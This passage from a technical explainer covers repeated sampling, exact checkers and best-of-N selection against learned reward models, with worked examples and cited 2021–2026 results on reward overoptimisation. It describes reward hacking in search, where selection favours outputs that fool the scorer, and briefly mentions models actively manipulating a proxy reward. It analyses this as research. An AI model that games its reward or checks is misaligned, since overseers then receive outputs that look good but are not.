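| Bay and Yearick | MATH-500 | 256 | 88% | 45% (vote) |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | Hard geometry | 8 → 16 | 60.3% → 68.9% | 37.9% → 38.0% (learned method) |

### Why coverage slows down

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ applies to one problem. A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its coverage grows more slowly than the formula predicts from the average $p$. The smaller Llama solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after 10 samples if every problem were equally hard. Using each problem's own solve rate, Iyengar calculates 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

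A simple case shows the size of the effect. If solve rates range evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 50%, and the share of problems still unsolved after N samples is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\, dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Nine samples per problem leave 10% of the problems unsolved, compared with 0.2% if every problem had $p = 0.5$. Each further halving of the unsolved share requires roughly doubling the number of samples.

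Adding a second model brings a limited gain because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar estimates that mixing the smaller Llama with Google's Gemma-7B would add 5 percentage points on MATH if their failures were independent, but the real gain was 1.6 points.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes the same slowdown for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Doubling the number of runs added 5.4 points the first time and only 1.5 the last time. Epoch AI then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Newer models have since scored much higher, so the plateau reflected the limits of GPT-5 rather than a limit of the problems.

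### Repeated sampling with newer models

Repeated sampling still works with an exact checker, though the computation could also be used in other ways. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 672 university-level competition problems stated in Lean. It solved 48 problems with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. An attempt counted only if the proof compiled without unfinished placeholders and contained the target statement word for word. A user with the same statements could apply the same check, so they would get these results without losing any correct proofs in selection.

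In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), eight open models had to answer two linked questions correctly in the same attempt. Average coverage rose from 8.2% with one sample to 33.3% with up to 128, although the sampling settings also changed between budgets.

The number of attempts has become a poor measure of effort. Rute (2026) points out in the Lean community's chat archive that some developers count every model call as an attempt, while others count a whole agent run, which may include thousands of model calls.

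McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, instead held the total amount of text constant. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised average coverage from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The newer models generally gained less. On a small FrontierMath sample, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

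This result is consistent with the formula, because shortening an attempt lowers $p$. If a long attempt succeeds 60% of the time and each short one 5% of the time, at least one of ten short attempts succeeds only 40% of the time. More attempts are certain to help only if each one is as likely to succeed as before.

The same researchers also measured how much a model gains from learning whether its answer was correct. They let each model submit many answers within one attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model received this feedback and 9.3 when it did not. Both conditions credited any correct submission, so the difference came from better search, not better selection.

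### Which checks work on a new question

That feedback relied on known answers, so a user with a new question would not have it. The 98.4% coverage on MATH also relied on known answers. Someone who sampled 10,000 answers from the same Llama to a new question of similar difficulty could expect about 41% accuracy from the selection methods that Brown and colleagues tested.

An answer key is more useful for training than for steering, because training needs it only while the weights are changing, while steering has to check every new output. Training can also interact with steering. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training on verifiable rewards can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while lowering its coverage over many attempts. Such a model would be better for a user with no checker but worse for one who can check 256 samples.

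Proof checkers work on new questions, provided that someone has written the formal statement. No one needs to know the proof beforehand. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a collection of open research problems that accepts Lean proofs from its users. The platform builds the theorem from its own stored statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs each check in a fresh, isolated environment. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in a benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. The paper leaves open how well this carries over to customers' software, where someone must write the specifications from scratch.

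*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a reader of such a proof needs to trust the checker but not the model's reasoning. This matters most for proofs that no person could read through, whatever method produced them. One example is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

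Tests also work at the time of use if they are available to the user. Each CodeContests problem comes with a few public tests, and the organisers keep the rest hidden. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample passed the hidden tests, which a contestant could not run. Iyengar instead used the public tests to choose a program and the full set to grade it, which is closer to a contestant's position.

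Numerical evaluators compute a score from the candidate itself. A program can measure how much of a box a set of pieces fills without knowing the best possible packing, so a search can improve on the best known solution. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs, relies on these evaluators.

### When most candidates score zero

A pass/fail check gives little guidance until a candidate passes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand draws, 100 draws all fail about 90% of the time. Best-of-N then cannot rank the candidates, because all 100 have the same score. One check yields about 0.01 bits of information on average when the pass probability is $p = 0.001$, compared with a full bit at $p = 0.5$.

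A failure also does not show which part of the candidate was wrong. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a system that trains a small model during the search. The small model suggests a change to an existing program, and a larger model with fixed weights writes the new version. An evaluator scores the result, and the score is used to train the small model. One task, Polyomino Packing, was to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly. Another, TriMul, was to speed up a calculation used in protein-structure prediction.

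Each search produced 3,840 candidates, of which 404 (10.5%) were invalid on Polyomino and 1,390 (36.2%) on TriMul. Invalid candidates scored zero, which did not show whether the small model had suggested a bad idea or the larger model had implemented it badly. Every invalid Polyomino program failed before it could run, so the evaluator never tested the idea. Most of the invalid TriMul programs ran but gave wrong results, which could have come from a bad idea or a bad implementation.

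In one Polyomino round, two suggestions for the same program described nearly the same change, an adjustment based on how densely the pieces were packed nearby. One resulting program used variables before defining them and scored 0. The other ran and scored 91.3 out of 100. Training therefore pushed the small model away from one suggestion and towards the other, nearly identical one. The idea was not much help by then, since the working version scored slightly below the program it had modified, but the 0 resulted from the coding error and was not evidence of that.

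Giving valid programs graded scores made this less of a problem. The system compared candidates in groups of 16, and every group contained at least one valid program. With a pass/fail reward and a pass probability of $p = 0.01$, all 16 would fail 85% of the time, leaving no difference in reward to compare. The Polyomino search eventually reached 91.89, above the best human score of 89.10.

Some checkers return more than a pass or a fail. When Lean rejects a proof, its error message gives the line that failed and what remained to be proved there. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a case in which five proofs failed at the same step. The system kept the five steps before that one, which Lean had accepted, and found another way to finish.

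Lean's messages can make each attempt more productive. Leang and colleagues list results for an earlier prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 43 of the 672 competition problems with 32 attempts at each, and 57 when it could use the messages to correct its proofs. The corrections took extra computation, and Leang and colleagues warn that corrected proofs often keep a mistake made early on. Their own prover started afresh each time and solved 88 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. By their estimate, this took slightly less computation than Goedel-Prover-V2 needed to solve 86 with 184 self-correcting attempts.

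## Why does picking the highest score select the scorer's mistakes?

With an exact check, drawing more outputs can only help. A learned reward, however, sometimes overestimates an output. Best-of-N returns the output with the highest score, so the more outputs it draws, the more likely it is to return an overestimated one.

Suppose that 20% of a base model's outputs for some prompt are good, and a reward model gives each of them 0.9. Another 79.9% are bad and score 0.3. The last 0.1% are also bad, but they share some feature that raises their score to 1.0. This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, because it scores a good output above a bad one in 99.9% of pairs.

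Best-of-N returns a good output if no draw scores 1.0 and at least one scores 0.9. The probability that no draw scores 1.0 is $0.999^N$, and this includes the cases in which every draw scores 0.3, which have probability $0.799^N$. The accuracy is therefore

$$0.999^N - 0.799^N$$

| N | Average score of the returned output | Accuracy with the reward model | Accuracy with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
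| 1 | 0.42 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 67% | 67% |
| 25 | 0.90 | 97% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 37% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.7% | 100% |

Up to about 25 draws, the reward model is nearly as useful as the exact checker. Beyond that, extra draws add almost nothing to the chance of finding a good output, but each one still has a 0.1% chance of producing an output that scores 1.0. From N = 1,609 onwards, the user would do better to take a single draw and ignore the scores. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady improvement.

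Small searches are safe here because the misleading outputs are rare. The chance of drawing at least one is at most 0.001 × N, or 2.5% at N = 25. More generally, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a reward model goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of its ranking, best-of-N loses at most Nδ in average true reward.

As N grows, the ranking below the highest score stops mattering. Iyengar derives an accuracy formula for any number of score levels and shows that accuracy approaches the share of good outputs at the highest level. That share is zero in the example. If half of the outputs scoring 1.0 were good, accuracy would approach 50%, however well the reward model ranked the others. At N = 64, the returned output already comes from the top 1% of the ranking 47% of the time. The usual accuracy measures, however, average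 over the whole ranking.

With a pass/fail checker, false positives limit how high accuracy can go but do not make it fall. If a program passed every output that scores 0.9 or more, accuracy would rise to 99.5% and stay there, because the misleading outputs would get the same score as the good ones instead of a higher one.

### The winner's curse

The example's reward model makes the same mistake every time. Random errors also favour the wrong outputs, an effect that Khalaf and colleagues compare to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the winner, who bid the most, has usually overestimated it. Similarly, an output can win best-of-N because it is good or because random error raised its score.

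Suppose that n outputs are equally good and that each score is the true quality plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error exceeds $z\sigma$ is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. The largest of n errors should be about where that chance equals 1/n, which gives

$$\text{inflation of the highest score} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

The formula gives 2.1σ for 10 outputs, 3.0σ for 100 and 3.7σ for 1,000. The exact averages are lower, at 1.5σ, 2.5σ and 3.2σ, but they also grow slowly.

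Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this inflation to estimate how many candidates a search can usefully compare. In their model, one candidate is correct, the other n − 1 are incorrect, and the correct one is better by a quality gap Δ. The correct candidate has one chance at a lucky error, while the incorrect ones have n − 1 chances between them. The best incorrect score catches up with the correct candidate's average score when $\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

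$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

| Quality gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2.33 | 16 |
| 3 | 91 |

The useful pool size is very sensitive to the noise. Reducing the noise by 22% raises Δ/σ from 2.33 to 3 and makes the useful pool more than five times as large.

The formula assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool is, which Dalal and colleagues describe as the hardest case. In best-of-N, the number of correct outputs grows in proportion to N, so correct outputs also get more chances to be scored too high. The formula's limit therefore shouldn't be read as the point where best-of-N starts to get worse. Even in the one-correct model, with Δ/σ = 3 and 91 candidates, which is at the limit, the correct one has the highest score 69% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a random choice.

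### Why independent noise is not enough

The winner's curse makes the winning score too high, but the winner can still be better than the outputs it beat. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a classification of such effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who call this form regressional Goodhart.

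Let the proxy reward be $\hat r = r^* + Z$, where the true reward $r^*$ and the error $Z$ are independent and Gaussian. Among outputs with proxy reward $s$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. The table shows how best-of-N performs in that case, when quality and error each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

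| N | Average winning score | Average true reward of the winner | True reward if the search could use $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winning score overstates the true reward by a factor of two at every N. The true reward still rises as N grows, because the formula increases with $s$. Gao and colleagues, however, measured true rewards that rose and then fell, and concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

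The result extends beyond the Gaussian case. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N never gets worse as N grows if the true reward is bounded, the errors are independent of it, and the logarithm of the errors' density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian. The true reward can otherwise have any distribution.

More noise of this kind makes accuracy improve more slowly as the number of samples, N, grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect, with Gaussian scores in each group. If the two groups have the same spread and correct answers score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. However, the failure rate shrinks much more slowly than it would with an exact checker, where it shrinks exponentially with N.

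### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors that are occasionally enormous can make the true reward fall. Such errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose good outputs have a true reward of 1, bad outputs have a true reward of 0, and the reward model adds an independent error to each. An output that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. The more likely an error of 9 is relative to an error of 10, the more likely the output is to be good. The table gives the ratio of these two likelihoods for three error distributions, and the accuracy that best-of-N approaches as N grows when 20% of the base model's outputs are good.

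| Error distribution | Ratio at a score of 10 | Ratio at a score of 100 | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 13,360 | $10^{43}$ | 100% |
| Laplace, density proportional to $e^{-\lvert z\rvert}$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Power law, density proportional to $1/\lvert z\rvert^3$ for large errors | 1.37 | 1.03 | 20% |

With Gaussian errors, an extreme score is overwhelming evidence that the output is good. But when errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. Moderate scores are still informative, so accuracy can rise at first before returning to the 20% that a random draw would give. Gui and colleagues prove the same three-way split for any bounded true reward.

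They also simulated the fall in true reward, using Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and fell before N = 512, whether the scores correlated weakly or strongly with quality. A stronger correlation moved the peak to a larger N and made the fall smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average of a random draw. So a heavy tail can be harmless at any N that a developer could use in practice.

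*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved related results for true rewards with no upper limit. In one of its models, the search returns a random output from those scoring above a rising threshold, which resembles best-of-N with growing N. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward returns to the base model's average as the score becomes extremely high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

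Kwa and colleagues' main result is that for any heavy-tailed reward, some distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. Many methods limit this divergence in the hope of keeping steered outputs in the region where the reward is accurate. Suppose that the base model produces an output scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for large $t$. A steered model could copy the base model in 999 answers out of 1,000 and return an output scoring over a million in the other one. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 1,000 or more, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.02 nats, compared with the 0.64 nats that the formula gives for best-of-4. If true rewards are bounded, its average true reward would hardly change, because only 0.1% of its answers differ.

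They note that a bounded reward function prevents this. Squashing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, for instance, would change the tilted distribution but not best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. The reward model in the opening example already has scores between 0 and 1 and still drives accuracy to zero. For best-of-N, heavy tails matter only because they put outputs of ordinary quality in the top ranks.

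Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately Gaussian, as did the smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests cannot rule out rarer extremes, and both reward models are now old. But if real reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error does not explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality explains them.

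### Errors that depend on the output

Gaussian noise can also make the true reward fall if bad outputs receive noisier scores than good ones. Yano and colleagues treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let correct answers have an average score of $\mu_c$ with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and let $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ be the same quantities for wrong answers. By the formula for the winner's curse, the two best scores are roughly $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log N}$ and $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log N}$. When N is small, the averages decide which is higher. When N is large, the answer depends on the standard deviations, however small the difference between them. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

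$$N^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The table applies this to correct answers that average 2 with a standard deviation of 1 and wrong answers that average 0.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Pairs ordered correctly | N at which wrong answers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Never |
| 1.25 | 89% | About 80 trillion |
| 1.5 | 87% | About 3,000 |
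| 2 | 81% | About 7 |

By this formula, a reward model that orders 89% of pairs correctly is safe at any practical N, while one at 87% could fail within a few thousand draws. The formula is a rough guide because it locates the crossover between the two best scores rather than the exact peak in accuracy, and it ignores how common correct answers are. If correct answers are rare, they have fewer chances at a high score, so the wrong answers catch up sooner.

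Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true rewards that vary continuously. If the noise is Gaussian and its size depends on the true reward, then as N grows, the winner's true reward approaches the value at which the noise is largest. This happens because the chance of an extreme score depends much more on the spread of the noise than on a bounded difference in true reward. If the noisiest outputs are worse than average, a large search does worse than a random draw. In one simulation, the true reward fell even though the ranking accuracy was 0.83.

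These models describe the errors that cause a fall but don't explain where those errors come from. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, caused most of the fall in their experiments. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. The search then finds answers longer than any in the data, where the score keeps rising with length but the quality does not.

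Length can be a misleading sign of quality even among ordinary answers. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a search against it will then find long answers that contain no more information. This is causal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues expect to behave much like regressional Goodhart, with smaller gains than the score indicates.

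In the remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

### What a small average error guarantees

Developers usually cannot see how a reward model's errors are distributed, but they can estimate its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the base model's own outputs. Huang and colleagues ask what they can guarantee about a steering method given $\varepsilon^2$. They define the method's regret as the amount by which its average true reward falls short of that of a target distribution $\pi^*$, such as the base model restricted to its good outputs.

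The answer depends on how much the target differs from the base model $\pi$, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If a fraction $p$ of the base model's outputs are good, and the target is the base model restricted to good outputs, then $C = 1/p$, so a larger coefficient means poorer coverage. The coefficient is 5 in the opening example and would be 100 if only 1% of outputs were good.

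Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every steering algorithm, however much computation it uses. For any coefficient of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ for which

$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The square root arises because an error of size $d$ on only a fraction $1/C$ of the base model's outputs adds just $d^2/C$ to the average squared error. An average of $\varepsilon^2$ therefore allows an error as large as $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on those outputs. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0016$, a typical error of 0.04, the error on those outputs can reach 0.4, and the theorem gives a regret of at least 0.1. More sampling cannot remove this regret, because the algorithm never observes the true reward. This is a worst case, and the regret with a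 particular reward model may be much lower.

Best-of-N has a further problem that gets worse as N grows. It can make an output up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the average squared error of the outputs it returns can be up to $N\varepsilon^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

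once N is large enough compared with $C$. The first term reflects the risk of not having drawn a good enough output, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects the selection of errors, and it grows. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret really does grow at about the rate of the second term. The earlier example of a reward model that is off by a full point on one output in 10,000 shows how this can happen. If those outputs are worthless but get a perfect score, and no others do, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time.

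Even with the best N, best-of-N has worst-case regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The general limit is of order $\varepsilon$, which is smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. Huang and colleagues describe another algorithm that matches this limit up to a constant factor, so the extra regret comes from best-of-N itself. Best-of-N does nearly as well as that algorithm when the target never requires a large increase in any single output's probability.

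The average squared error can also make a reward model look worse than it is. In the opening example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.075 if good outputs have a true reward of 1 and bad ones 0. Nearly all of this error comes from scoring ordinary bad outputs 0.3 instead of 0, which does no harm because they still rank below the good ones. At N = 25, the second term of the bound is 1.4. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound then guarantees nothing, even though best-of-25 is 97% accurate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative for this reason.

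### How many times the true reward can turn

In the examples so far, the true reward either keeps improving or has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and their own variant, Best-of-Poisson, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as the search gets stronger. It can therefore rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. For problems with correct and incorrect answers, Yano and colleagues give conditions that distinguish these four cases.

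| Case | True reward at first | True reward later | Does a random correct answer usually outscore a random wrong one? | Which answers dominate the very highest scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Yes | Correct |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Yes | Wrong |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | No | Correct |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | No | Wrong |

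The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" describes the shape of the curve if hacking occurs, but it does not show that hacking must occur, despite its name. One of its four cases is steady improvement, which independent Gaussian noise produces.

The theorem is also too broad, because it is stated for every bounded true reward. Suppose one output in a million in the opening example is good and scores 1.1. Accuracy still rises to 97% and then falls to about 1% by N = 10,000, but it climbs back to 63% by N = 1,000,000 because the search has begun to find these rare good outputs.

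Gui and colleagues prove a version that includes the missing condition. Suppose we rank the base model's outputs by proxy reward and plot the average true reward at each rank. The best-of-N curve, which shows true reward as N increases, has no more turning points than this plot. If the true reward rises with rank and then falls near the top, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak, so a developer who sees the true reward begin to fall can stop increasing N.

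Before that point, the measured curve may show no sign of a decline. A developer who tested the opening example's reward model with up to 20 outputs per prompt would see accuracy climb to 97% and still be rising at N = 20. The developer couldn't tell from that curve whether accuracy would keep improving or, as happens with this reward model, drop to under 1% at N = 5,000.

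## How soon does a learned reward break, and what do the winning outputs look like?

To find when a learned reward starts to mislead, a developer has to measure the true reward as the search grows. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* with GSM8K, their set of grade-school math problems. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the stored one, and trained a reward model of the same size on the labels. Given only a new problem and a proposed solution, the reward model had to predict whether the final answer would match the stored one.

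Picking the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave slightly better accuracy than a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches turn up adversarial solutions that fool the reward model. "Adversarial" is a strong word, since the base model generated its solutions without using the scores and selection alone found the misleading ones.

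The figure of 400 applies to one reward model on one kind of problem, and to a method that returns only the highest-scoring solution. Choosing the answer by a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy further. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

### The curve for best-of-N

Cobbe and colleagues could check outputs against an answer key, but for open-ended requests someone has to judge them. Gao and colleagues needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. They treated its scores as the true reward and used them to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000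 of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they ran best-of-N against each proxy and scored the winners with the large model.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The average gain in true reward over the base model closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000. They then tested it with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held up.

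The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, and its value there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. Best-of-N needs a large N to get that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. The table shows this for a made-up proxy whose gain peaks at 4 nats.

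| N | KL divergence in nats | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 81% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

On a curve like this, a developer who overshoots the best N mainly wastes computation and loses relatively little quality. Best-of-6 already captures about three quarters of the possible gain. But the curve averages over many prompts, and the result for a single prompt can be much worse.

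Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$ and reached higher true rewards. More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000 of them. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the choices barely better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

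Gao and colleagues compared base models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which suggests that the larger model did not find the reward model's flaws sooner. The larger model gained less from the search because its answers were already better without it. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much stronger models.

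Gao and colleagues also trained the base model against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the peak in true reward and to pass it. Its results fitted a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. So a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first gained less true reward for the same rise in proxy reward, but it reached a higher peak.

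Some training methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that they also over-optimise, with the same rise and fall in quality. Runs that could move furthest from the starting model peaked after only a quarter of the data.

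### How much search a data set supports

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the steering method may move $K$ nats from the base model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Their derivation starts with a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Two limits then apply to the average gain Δ:

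$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

Both limits have the form of the winner's-curse formula, $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, applied to quality instead of error. The first arises because moving $K$ nats is roughly like choosing among $e^K$ responses. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so steering can do no better than the best of those $2pM$.

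With $M$ = 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the second limit takes over at 7.6 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 5,400 draws, and the gain cannot exceed 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the second limit takes over at about 54,000 draws, and the maximum gain rises to 4.45σ. Ten times as much data therefore supports up to ten times as many draws, but using both raises the maximum gain by only 14%.

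These are upper limits. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets that come within a constant factor of a similar formula, with $p\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $1 + 2pM$. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, that formula stops growing at 1.5 nats, or about best-of-11. The gap between 11 and 5,400 is too wide for a developer to choose N from the theory, but the theory does explain why returns to data diminish so quickly.

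To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward at any $N$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The first two fits both imply that the peak grows very slowly with $M$. The results for this proxy can't distinguish between them, though those for the larger proxies support $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels are free of noise.

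The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fits were looser. It also held when an approximation of the tilted distribution replaced best-of-N.

Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each one. The smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used the true reward to find the best N for each proxy. A developer without access to it would probably choose a worse N and get a lower true reward.

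Developers also can't rely on accuracy on held-out comparisons to choose a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between that accuracy and the quality of the trained model once they held model size fixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that write out their reasoning with ones that give only a verdict. The reasoning models did better on fixed comparisons but usually gave worse results than the verdict-only models when a language model trained against them. Some half-trained reward models also gave better results than the finished versions. Both papers' results concern training, but they may also apply to best-of-N, which selects the outputs that the reward model scores highest.

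### Choosing a robot's next move

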